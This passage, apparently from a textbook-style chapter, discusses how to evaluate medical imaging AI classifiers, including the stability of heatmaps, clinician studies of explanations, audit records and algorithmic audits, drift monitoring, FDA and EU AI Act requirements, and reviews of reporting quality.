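Suppose x₁ measures the bright rim of a lesion and x₂ measures the swelling around it, and the two are almost always nearly equal in the training scans. Scores of 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then give nearly identical predictions on those scans, so the random seed determines which one training reaches. The resulting networks would have nearly the same AUC, but one heatmap would highlight the rim and another the swelling.

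In a large dataset, enough patients have a rim without swelling, or swelling without a rim, to favour one solution. The 40 diseased patients in the example cohort may include only one or two such cases, and a real network has far more than two ways to fit its training scans. Arun and colleagues trained their collapsed-lung networks on 8,646 images, but for most methods the maps from two training runs got less than half the score of a perfect match on their similarity index. Maps from networks trained on 120 scans would probably vary more.

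A map that changes with the seed is not necessarily wrong, because two networks need not work in the same way, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. But a radiologist who sees one map cannot tell whether a different seed would have moved it. The developers of the example classifier could train it ten times on the same folds with different seeds, and report for how many patients the brightest region stays in the same place. If the maps move while the probabilities stay the same, the developers should not present any one map as the reason for the diagnosis. Averaging the ten maps gives a more stable map, but it explains the average of the ten networks, so the hospital would have to use all ten.

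### Studies with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a hospital if it does not improve doctors' diagnoses. To measure this, a study must compare doctors working alone, doctors given the classifier's output, and doctors given both the output and the explanation. It must also include cases where the classifier is wrong, because explanations can help doctors most in those cases.

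For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

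| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased model's explanations should have warned clinicians that something was wrong, but the difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Written cases leave out much of the information doctors have at the bedside, so the effects could be larger or smaller in practice.

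*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The gain from the AI predictions was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heatmaps was not. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and their preferences do not show that counterfactuals improve diagnosis.

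Studies with stronger results tend to have weaker designs. In the lung cancer study mentioned above, three radiologists were 96.7% accurate on the 912 images without heatmaps and 99.9% accurate with them, and they read about 25% faster with them. But they always read each image first without the heatmap, so some of the gain may come from seeing it a second time. The design also cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from that of knowing what the AI had found. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so the study measured whether explanations persuade people, which is a benefit only if the advice is right.

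Developers often ask clinicians to rate heatmaps instead. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated 100 heatmaps for plausibility, with an average score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified images. The example cohort would include 30 misclassified patients (24 false alarms and 6 missed cases), and these would be the most informative to show to readers.

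Favourable ratings can also reflect only clinicians' confidence. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes a study of sepsis treatment recommendations in which clinicians found the AI more useful and were more confident when they saw which features it had used. Extra confidence does harm if the advice is wrong, so Lekadir and colleagues recommend checking for over-reliance.

### Does a classifier need to be explained?

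Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors should rely on thorough testing rather than on explanations. They pointed out that a heatmap leaves the doctor to guess what the network found in the highlighted area, and that people tend to guess it found what they would have looked for. In their view, current explanation methods cannot show that an individual prediction is right, whereas careful internal and external validation gives direct evidence of how often predictions are right. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (2024), Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues describe the same disagreement in veterinary medicine and recommend that clinicians help decide how explainable each tool should be.

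The main technical argument for explanations is that validation can miss shortcut learning, because a model that relies on a shortcut will pass if every available test set contains it. Heatmaps can reveal the shortcut without data from another hospital. Clinicians who reviewed PulmoX-Net's heatmaps found that 9% of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. This supports having developers examine many heatmaps, which Ghassemi and colleagues also accept, but it is a much weaker reason to show a doctor a single heatmap. Heatmaps also miss shortcuts that have no location, such as a difference in overall brightness between two scanners.

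Others argue that explanations protect patients at the point of care. Basile and colleagues want explainable interfaces so that clinicians can question the output and avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review from September 2026, calls explainability "a clinical and ethical imperative" even though explanations may be unstable or misleading. It relies on clinicians' oversight to limit the harm. The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had that role, but most of the harm from the biased model remained.

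The ethical argument for explanations does not depend on accuracy. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, 87.8% of respondents would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. Patients may reasonably want to know why a hospital offered them a biopsy, but a heatmap is a poor answer. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) concludes that patients and doctors mainly need to understand where the data came from, how well the model performs, how it might be biased and how uncertain it is. Developers can provide all of that for a network that nobody can explain, if they have validated it properly. The example developers would therefore do more for patients by testing their classifier at a second hospital than by adding heatmaps.

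Radiologists may still want to see where the abnormality is. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate it instead of relying on a classifier's heatmap. For the example cohort, experts would have to outline the disease in 40 patients, which is feasible, and the developers could compare the outlines with a second expert's. The network's outlines would not explain the classifier's probability, but a radiologist could check each one against the scan.

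## Records, logs and audits

Suppose a second hospital is considering the example classifier and sends an auditor to check the claim that it finds 85% of diseased patients. The auditor has to reconstruct which patients the study included, who labelled them, which code and settings produced the model, which version gave which results, and who has changed anything since. If a rerun found 31 of the 40 diseased patients instead of 34, the auditor would need records to tell whether the cause was a different random seed, a newer software library or a mistake in the original work.

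### Records from the study

A dataset description covers the source of the scans, the scanners and protocols, the people who labelled the scans, and every step of image preparation. A flow diagram shows how the developers reached the final number of patients. In the example study, the hospital might have scanned 163 patients and excluded 21 without a confirmed diagnosis, 8 with earlier surgery and 14 with unusable scans, leaving 120. The 14 unusable scans matter most to an auditor. If 9 of those patients had the disease, and a hospital using the classifier would get no result for them, it would find 34 of 49 diseased patients, or 69%.

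Developers write an analysis plan before they see any results. For the example study, it would specify the 25% threshold, the settings to try, the five folds and the subgroups. Depositing the plan in a public registry gives it a date, so an auditor can tell whether the developers chose the threshold in advance or searched for one that made the results look better.

The auditor can also compare the plan with a log of training runs. The nested cross-validation and the final model take 150 runs in total. If the log lists 1,500 runs, the developers probably repeated the whole procedure ten times, and the auditor would ask why the paper reports only one result.

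Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, point out that shared code often lacks details such as its structure, the other software it depends on, its licence and how it was tested. They plan to extend TRIPOD with a checklist for these details. They also separate the code that analyses the data from the code that applies the finished model to a new patient, because a team may share one without the other. For the example classifier, the auditor would need both, along with the random seeds, the library versions and the saved parameters of each model. Developers can identify each data file and model by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

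The easiest useful record to keep is a table of the 120 predictions, with each patient's fold, scanner, probability and diagnosis. An outsider could use it to recalculate the AUC, the calibration plot and every confidence interval without seeing a scan. Item 40b of STARD-AI covers whether the study's outputs are stored and auditable. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for a study of software that detects AI-written text, marks this item as new in the 2025 version, while the items on registration and the protocol date from 2015.

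Authors can attach a checklist to a paper without supplying any of this. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which accompanies a preprint on a classifier that uses acoustic features, the entries for sample size, error analysis, registration, protocol, data and code, and stored outputs are blank. The preprint may cover some of these points elsewhere, but an auditor could not use the checklist to find them.

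### Records for a tool in use

A model card is a short summary of a model for people who did not build it. For the example classifier, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, trained on 120 patients from one hospital |
| Intended use | Helping radiologists decide which clinic patients need a further test |
| Not intended for | Screening, emergency triage, or scanners other than A and B |
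| Output | Probability of disease, positive at 25% or above |
| Performance, internal validation only | Sensitivity 85% (71% to 93%), specificity 70% (59% to 79%), AUC 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Known weaknesses | Probabilities may be too extreme, and the classifier found only 9 of 12 cases on scanner B |

A model card is one way to follow the documentation practice in FUTURE-AI. Lekadir and colleagues suggest four documents: a leaflet for patients and health professionals, a technical document for developers and regulators, a publication that follows a reporting guideline, and a risk management file. The file lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each risk is, and what the team will do about it. Example risks include staff using the tool on patients outside the target population and a technician using a tool meant for physicians. Lekadir and colleagues' earlier version of the guideline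 gives reassessment every six months as an example.

Usage logs record how a classifier is used for each patient after its release. Lekadir and colleagues recommend logging the input data, the prediction, the clinical decision and any problems, in a way that protects privacy. Recording both the prediction and the decision lets the hospital see how often doctors overrule the classifier and whether they were right to. The log should also include the model version, because version 1.1 may not have the same sensitivity as version 1.0.

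*Article 12* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to have logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let users check the system's operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates this into engineering terms as a log of predictions, a record of training experiments, and identifiers for each version of the data and each complete run that produced a model.

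*Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives six months as the minimum retention period for logs. That is too short for some diagnoses. If a hospital first learns from a follow-up scan a year later that a patient was ill, it will need the original log entry to find out what the classifier predicted.

The technical documentation under Article 11 covers most of the other records. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), it should describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and the processes for training, testing and validation, and providers should keep it up to date. The table matches each record to the documents. Numbers in the second column refer to FUTURE-AI's six traceability practices: risk management (1), documentation (2), quality control (3), periodic auditing and updating (4), logging (5) and governance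 (6).

| Record | FUTURE-AI practice | TRIPOD+AI items | STARD-AI items | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset description and participant flow | 2 | 5a, 20a | 11–14, 24 | Article 11 |
| Analysis plan | 2 | 18c, 18d | 36, 37 | Article 11, for testing and validation |
| Code, settings and environment | 2 | 18f, 22 | 40a | Article 11 |
| Model card | 2 | 15, 22 | 13, 15a–15d | Articles 11 and 13 |
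| Risk management file | 1 | None | None | Articles 9 and 11 |
| Usage logs and input checks | 3, 5 | None | 40b, for the study's outputs only | Article 12 |
| Monitoring results and change history | 4, 6 | 12f, 24 | None | Articles 11 and 72 |

The reporting guidelines have little on the last three rows because they apply to studies, which end before most of these records begin. Governance, the sixth practice, covers "who changed what". Lekadir and colleagues recommend naming the people responsible for maintenance, auditing and supervision, and deciding in advance who is responsible for errors and how patients harmed by them will be compensated.

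### An audit, step by step

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for finding out how a medical AI system fails. It adapts a general audit framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, which already included failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under particular conditions, whereas an error may happen only once. Developers can run the audit, and so can a hospital that uses the tool but cannot change it.

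The auditor first defines the scope, which is the tool's intended use and the effect it should have on patients. The example classifier is meant to help radiologists select clinic patients for a further test, and the hoped-for effect is earlier diagnosis. The auditor also defines any outcomes too serious to accept at all.

The auditor next maps possible failures by following a patient from referral to treatment, listing what could go wrong at each step, and ranking the risks by a risk priority number. This number combines how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how easily staff would detect it. In an audit of a system for detecting hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 but left out detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures.

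If the example hospital scans 120 patients a quarter, it can expect about 6 missed cases and 24 false alarms. The auditor might score a missed case 4 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and a false alarm 2 for severity and 3 for occurrence. Multiplying the scores gives 8 and 6, so missed cases rank higher. Liu and colleagues caution that the product is only for ranking risks and does not measure safety.

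The auditor then collects the records. Liu and colleagues treat the complete training data as a low priority, because errors on training patients reveal little about errors in use. They consider it more practical to obtain a datasheet, which describes how the developers gathered, processed and labelled the data.

For the example study, the auditor also needs the five models from the outer folds. The final model was trained on all 120 patients, including the six whom the classifier missed, so it might label those six correctly. To investigate a missed case, the auditor has to use the model trained without that patient.

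#### The six missed cases

In exploratory error analysis, the auditor looks at every error and searches for common features and surprises. Suppose a radiologist reviews the six missed cases and finds the following:

| Patient | Outer fold | Scanner | Predicted probability | Lesion size | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A | 3% | 31 mm | Near the edge of the scan |
| 2 | 3 | B | 8% | 6 mm | |
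| 3 | 5 | B | 11% | 7 mm | |
| 4 | 1 | A | 16% | 8 mm | |
| 5 | 3 | B | 19% | 9 mm | |
| 6 | 4 | A | 23% | 18 mm | Blurred by movement |

Four of the six missed lesions are under 10 mm, but the auditor can't interpret this without knowing how common small lesions are. The radiologist therefore measures the lesions of all 40 diseased patients and finds that 10 are under 10 mm. The classifier missed 4 of those 10 and 2 of the other 30.

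If lesion size made no difference, at least four of the six missed cases would be small lesions by chance about 2.6% of the time. However, the auditor found this pattern by searching for patterns. Among ten unrelated features, each as common as small lesions, at least one would show a pattern this strong by chance almost a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as a way to identify possible risks, which a larger sample should then confirm.

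Subgroup tests also cover features that the auditor chose in advance, such as age, sex and scanner. The classifier missed three patients on each scanner, but scanner B was used for far fewer patients, and all three lesions missed on it were small. If 5 of the 12 diseased patients on scanner B had small lesions, compared with 5 of 28 on scanner A, scanner B's lower sensitivity could come from its images, its patients or both, and 12 patients are too few to tell which.

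The miss in Patient 1 is surprising, because a radiologist would be unlikely to overlook a 31 mm lesion. The preprocessing record shows that the software crops each scan to its central part, which removed most of this lesion and may explain the miss. An adversarial test can check this explanation. Liu and colleagues use the term for deliberately changing or choosing inputs to see when a system fails.

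The auditor shifts the scan so that the crop keeps the whole lesion, runs it through the fold 5 model, and gets a probability of 61%. The auditor then takes ten scans that the classifier labelled correctly and shifts each lesion to the edge. Eight of the ten now get probabilities below 25%. This confirms the failure mode and shows that the preparation software causes it.

Before deciding what to do, the auditor should find out whether human readers make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals rarely monitor human readers' accuracy on a specific task. If radiologists reading the scans without the classifier also miss patients 2 to 5, the classifier has not made these patients' care worse, provided that a negative result doesn't make radiologists less careful.

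#### Choosing what to change

Developers can retrain the model, move the threshold or change the instructions for use. Lowering the example classifier's threshold to 10% would catch four of the six missed cases but add 18 false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra case, which exceeds the hospital's limit of three. Widening the crop is a better remedy, and the developers should then repeat the whole nested cross-validation. The new estimate would still be slightly optimistic because patient 1 prompted the change, so measuring how well version 1.1 works requires new patients.

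A hospital that cannot change the model can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it. Restricting use works only if staff can recognise the affected patients beforehand. Staff know which scanner was used, so a second radiologist could read every scan from scanner B. They cannot exclude patients with small lesions in advance, because someone has to find a lesion before measuring it. Liu and colleagues also warn that excluding groups of patients could create a two-tier service in which some receive worse care.

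### What audits have found

The hip fracture audit shows that an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. Liu and colleagues report that the system's error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% in patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. The auditors noticed these patients among the errors, then labelled every such case in the dataset to calculate the rate. The system also missed an extremely obvious fracture. One proposed remedy was to exclude patients with deformed hips from the system's intended use if monitoring confirmed the problem.

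*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit also found lower sensitivity at the threshold the developers had fixed in advance. Sensitivity can fall in this way while the AUC stays the same. If a new scanner lowered every score from the example classifier, so that an old 50% came out as 25%, the AUC would stay at 0.85, but the classifier would find only 27 of the 40 diseased patients at its 25% threshold, down from 34.

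Liu and colleagues describe other tests that found similar gaps. A model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes had a specificity of 73% to 92% across ten external datasets, so some clinics would get more than three times as many false alarms per healthy patient as others.

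Recent audits have also examined datasets. Duong and colleagues' 2026 audit of a public brain tumour collection, described earlier, found from the images alone that most test scans had a copy in the training set. Such an audit can undermine many published results, because many teams use the same collection, but it cannot show how a particular tool performs in a hospital.

Liu and colleagues do not specify who should conduct audits, since audits require a combination of clinical, statistical and computing skills that few people have. They cite a recommendation by the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists that each imaging department appoint a responsible radiologist to conduct them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, interprets several FUTURE-AI practices, including logging and periodic audits for drift,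 as duties of sonographers. Staff can record problems as they arise, but they would still need a statistician to judge whether a run of errors is due to more than chance.

### Monitoring and changing a released model

Even a frozen model can become less accurate as hospitals change, which is called drift. Doctors may start referring patients earlier, a new scanner may produce different images, or the reference standard may change. Lekadir and colleagues recommend periodic audits, for example every year, with datasets and dates that the team sets in advance. The audits should also check whether doctors have changed how they respond to the tool.

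The simplest check tracks the share of patients labelled positive, which doesn't require knowing their diagnoses. The example classifier labelled 58 of its 120 patients positive, or 48%. In another 120 patients from the same population, that share would usually vary by chance between 39% and 57%. A share of 30% would therefore justify investigating whether the patients, the scanner or the software had changed. The check can miss problems, because a classifier can make more errors while labelling the same share of patients positive.

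Measuring sensitivity after release is harder. If the hospital does further tests only on patients whom the classifier labels positive, it will find 34 cases and never learn of the other 6, so the logs will appear to show 100% sensitivity. The hospital also has to follow up some of the 62 patients labeled negative. In a random sample of 20 of them, it should expect to find about two missed cases.

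Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider a hard stop, a minimum performance agreed in advance below which they withdraw the tool immediately. Such a rule is hard to set when there are few diseased patients. Suppose the example hospital confirms the diagnosis of every patient, sees 40 diseased patients a quarter, and withdraws the classifier if it misses 10 or more of them. If the true sensitivity is still 85%, the hospital will withdraw the classifier by chance in about 7% of quarters, which means at least one false withdrawal in about one year in four. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the rule has an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a given quarter. Using a year's patients for each decision would reduce false withdrawals but leave a failing tool in use for longer.

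#### Planning changes in advance

Monitoring is of little use if the developers cannot act on it. In the United States, a company may need new FDA authorization to change an authorized device. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for specified future changes together with the device itself. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) summarises the final guidance of August 2025, in which the plan has three parts:

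1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each one, including how the company will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate the result.
3. An assessment of how the modifications could affect safety and effectiveness.

A plan for the example classifier might allow yearly recalibration with the two-parameter formula. The protocol could require separate groups of patients for fitting and testing the formula, and could set the calibration slope and sensitivity that the new version must reach. The impact assessment would cover how recalibration changes who gets a further test by moving some patients across the 25% threshold. Adding a new disease to the output would create a different product, and the company would do better to apply for it separately.

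The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment. According to the Commission's summary, *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

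Device makers already monitor their products under EU device law, and the Act lets them build on their existing plans, but they will still have to satisfy both sets of rules. The industry association MedTech Europe notes in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that the 2026 amendment did not create a separate route for medical technologies.

#### One standard so far

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, in October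 2026. The others were still in development.

A quality management system governs how an organisation works, for example who approves a new model version and how staff handle complaints. It supports the change history and the assignment of responsibilities, but it does not specify what the example developers should put in a log entry, how they should measure robustness or what accuracy is good enough. Until the remaining standards appear, providers have to work out those details themselves and persuade assessors that their choices comply with the Act.

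### Privacy, trade secrets and the limits of a file

Developers often say they cannot disclose patients' data. In such cases, Pollard and colleagues recommend sharing the code with a demonstration dataset or synthetic data, so that others can run and test it. This helps outsiders find programming errors, but results on synthetic patients cannot confirm that the classifier finds 85% of real ones. The table of 120 predictions would allow a better check and contains far less personal information than the scans, though age, sex and a rare diagnosis might still identify someone in a small cohort. If the table is too sensitive to share, an auditor could work inside the hospital and take away only the results.

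Companies want to protect their models and training data. Liu and colleagues accept that auditors will rarely get the code and parameters, and argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. This works well for testing performance. A hospital that runs the classifier on its own recent patients, who cannot have been in the training data, can measure its sensitivity without knowing how the network works.

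However, submitting cases to a classifier cannot show how the company obtained its published figures. To check whether scans of the same patient were in both the training and test data, an auditor needs records of how the data were split. A regulator or independent assessor can examine these records in confidence, so trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees them but a weak reason not to keep them.

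Complete records also do not prove that a model is accurate. In Yagis and colleagues' experiments, networks that could not recognise Parkinson's disease in new patients reached about 95% accuracy when the researchers split the data by slice rather than by patient. A developer could document such a study perfectly, with a dated plan, public code and a full log, but the records would help only if a reader noticed the faulty split. A reader could detect it from a list of the patient and slice numbers in each group, but not from an entry such as "80% training, 20% test".

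Careful records cannot make a small study more precise. An auditor could reproduce all 120 predictions of the example classifier exactly, and the interval for its sensitivity would still run from 71% to 93%.

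## How far published studies and authorised devices follow the guidance

Few teams give an auditor as much information as the example developers would. Reviewers have scored hundreds of published models against the guidance documents, and others have read the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Both groups found large gaps in what was reported, although a team may have done work that its paper leaves out.

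### The picture in 2021

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, screened a random tenth of the articles that a PubMed search returned for 2018 and 2019. They found 152 studies that developed a medical prediction model with machine learning, and assessed them with the 2019 version of PROBAST. They rated 148 of 171 analyses (152 models and 19 external validations), or 87%, at high risk of bias, including 56 of the 58 models meant for diagnosis.

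The statistical analysis was usually the weak point. For 56% of the models, developers had fewer than ten patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor, which the reviewers considered too few. Developers mishandled missing data in 41% of the models and overfitting in 39%. The reviewers could confirm for only 10% that developers had used suitable performance measures, which include calibration as well as discrimination.

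Andaur Navarro and colleagues excluded models that read images, but they cite an earlier review of deep learning for medical imaging in which reviewers rated 58 of 81 studies at high risk of bias.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) searched for models that diagnosed covid-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans, and found 2,212 papers. Of these, 415 passed a first screening, and 62 also passed a quality check. They concluded that none of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* reports that only about one in five models came with shared code. Many teams had also trained on datasets that were assembled from other datasets and contained duplicate images, which can cause the leakage described earlier.

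### What imaging studies report

The largest recent review of imaging models is *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025). It scored 325 studies published up to July 2024 against CLAIM, which it divided into 53 items, and the 30 practices of FUTURE-AI. The average study met 28.9 of the CLAIM items and scored 5.1 out of 30 on FUTURE-AI.

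| Practice | Share of the 325 studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the model on external data | 22% |
| Analysed robustness or sensitivity | 14% |
| Described a method for explaining the output | 13% |
| Made the code available | 7% |
| Stated the intended sample size and how they chose it | 4% |
| Registered the study | 3% |
| Made the data available | 2% |

The FUTURE-AI score is not as bad as it sounds, because the final guideline appeared after all these studies, and several of its practices, such as usage logs, make little sense for a model that no hospital uses. The low shares for external testing and sample size are harder to excuse, because statisticians were asking for both long before AI guidelines existed.

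Studies that do test externally often use very few patients. Spaanderman and colleagues list the 20 highest-scoring studies with an external test. For that test, twelve used a single centre and ten used 61 patients or fewer. A full external validation of the example classifier would need about 770 patients.

The same list gives a confidence interval for the AUC in only 12 of the 20 cases, and at least one of those intervals looks too narrow. A model that distinguishes two kinds of fatty tumour had an AUC of 0.88 in 50 patients, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.91. With 25 patients in each group, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives roughly 0.78 to 0.98. The narrower interval probably measures something else, such as variation between repeated runs, but the study would still satisfy a checklist item on reporting uncertainty.

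Smaller reviews report similar figures for external validation. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, 11 of 34 imaging studies had external validation and 6 used methods for explaining the output. Of the 117 papers reviewed in *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics*, 79% lacked external validation and 68% used patients from one centre. None of the dental studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* had an external test, and only one justified its sample size, although they met 73% of the CLAIM items on average. A paper can therefore meet most CLAIM items without an external test, which is the evidence a hospital most needs.

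The figures for explanations count papers that used a method such as a heatmap. They don't show how many authors tested whether the heatmap reflected the model, but that number is probably far smaller.

Calibration is harder to count because CLAIM has no separate item for it, so reviewers who score papers with CLAIM may not check for it. Reviewers who do check find that few studies report it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models* reviewed eight studies on salivary gland tumours, of which two had an external test and one reported calibration. *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, which maps studies of a heart disease onto TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, reports that external testing and explanations have become more common, but that only a minority of recent studies reported calibration and few published their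 code.

STARD-AI came too late to have influenced most of the studies in these reviews.

### How much a risk-of-bias rating is worth

Reviewers have begun to apply PROBAST+AI, and their ratings vary widely. *Performance of Deep Learning in Classifying Age-Related Macular Degeneration From Images* covers a disease of the retina. *Radiomics-Based AI for Predicting Neoadjuvant Immunochemotherapy Pathological Response* covers models that predict how lung tumours respond to drugs given before surgery. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* covers software that looks for blocked brain arteries on CT scans. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* covers models that predict which women who had diabetes in pregnancy will develop it later.

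| Subject | Tool | Rated at high risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning models of all kinds except image reading, 2018–2019 | PROBAST | 148 of 171 analyses |
| Macular degeneration | PROBAST+AI, evaluation | 7 of 28 studies |
| Lung tumours | PROBAST+AI, evaluation | 7 of 23 studies |
| Diabetes after pregnancy | PROBAST+AI, overall | 10 of 10 studies |
| Blocked brain arteries | PROBAST+AI, evaluation | 0 of 10 studies |
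| Blocked brain arteries | QUADAS-3 | 10 of 10 studies |

The change from 87% to 25% or 30% in the table should not be read as progress, because the subjects and the people who made the judgements differ. The last two rows concern the same ten studies and the same review. With PROBAST+AI, the reviewers rated nine studies at low risk of bias and one as unclear. With QUADAS-3, they rated all ten at high risk, in each case partly because of how the study had selected its patients. PROBAST+AI also has a section on participants, so the difference does not come only from the two tools covering different topics.

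Some of the low ratings also seem too lenient. The review of lung tumour models raised serious concerns about development in only 2 of 23 studies. But radiomics models usually start from hundreds of features, and the sample sizes calculated earlier suggest that few imaging cohorts are large enough for that many.

Two people using the same tool to assess a study's risk of bias often disagree. Raw agreement can hide this, because two assessors who each rated a random 87% of studies at high risk would still agree on 77% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which draws on 139 reviews that used the original PROBAST, reports kappas of only 0.04 to 0.26 for the tool's four domains.

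Training can improve agreement between PROBAST raters. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) gave 20 studies to six raters who had never used PROBAST and had only the published instructions. Their agreement on the overall rating was 0.07, on a scale similar to kappa. The raters then discussed every question, settled their disagreements, and wrote a manual with decision rules for melanoma studies. On 22 further studies their agreement rose to 0.48, but for the analysis domain, which accounts for most ratings of high risk of bias, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.29. Kaiser and colleagues add that another group, trained together in the same way, might settle on a different standard.

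Agreement can be better than this. In a large set of covid-19 models, pairs of experts who had planned in advance how to answer the questions usually reached the same overall rating independently. Spaanderman and colleagues raised their agreement on CLAIM from 0.58 to 0.80 by discussing a subset of papers, but they measured the improvement on those same papers. Kaiser and colleagues used new studies, which is a harder and fairer test.

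The specific counts are more useful to a developer than the overall ratings, because readers are more likely to agree on whether a team tested its model at another hospital than on whether its analysis put the results at high risk of bias.

### Poor reporting, poor conduct and ticked boxes

Authors don't always report everything they did. For 52% of the models that Andaur Navarro and colleagues assessed, the paper gave no information about whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors. Missing information doesn't explain why 87% were rated high, however, because the reviewers rated a domain "unclear" when information was missing and "high" only when they saw a flaw. The most common flaw was too few patients per predictor, judged by the rule of ten. Riley and colleagues consider that rule too simple, so the reviewers probably judged some studies too harshly and others too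 leniently.

The meaning of a missing item depends on the item. Although 96% of the tumour studies give no reason for their sample size, some of them may still have had enough patients. But researchers have good reason to report a successful external test, so if a paper doesn't mention one, the team almost certainly didn't run one or didn't like the result.

Well-conducted studies tend to be better reported. In *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of the items on a related checklist, MI-CLAIM, and the other studies reported 63%. Part of this link arises because reviewers can rate a study as low risk only if the paper contains the details they need.

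A completed checklist is not fully reliable evidence that a study followed the guidance. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of 118 papers. Of these, 70 mentioned following CLAIM in some way without supplying proof, and only 12 included a completed checklist. When the reviewers compared those checklists with the papers, an average of 81% of the claims were correct. On the original 42 items, that would mean about eight wrong answers per paper.

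The survey of 117 radiomics papers had similar findings. Only seven papers included a checklist or quality score that the authors had filled in. Authors who scored their own study for quality gave it, on average, 7.2 points more than the reviewers thought justified.

Promises to share data are often not kept. In about a quarter of the tumour studies (82), the authors offered their data on reasonable request. Spaanderman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gabelica and colleagues, who tested such offers and received data from 6.8% of the authors. At that rate, about 6 of the 82 offers would lead to any data being shared.

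### Whether guidelines change what authors do

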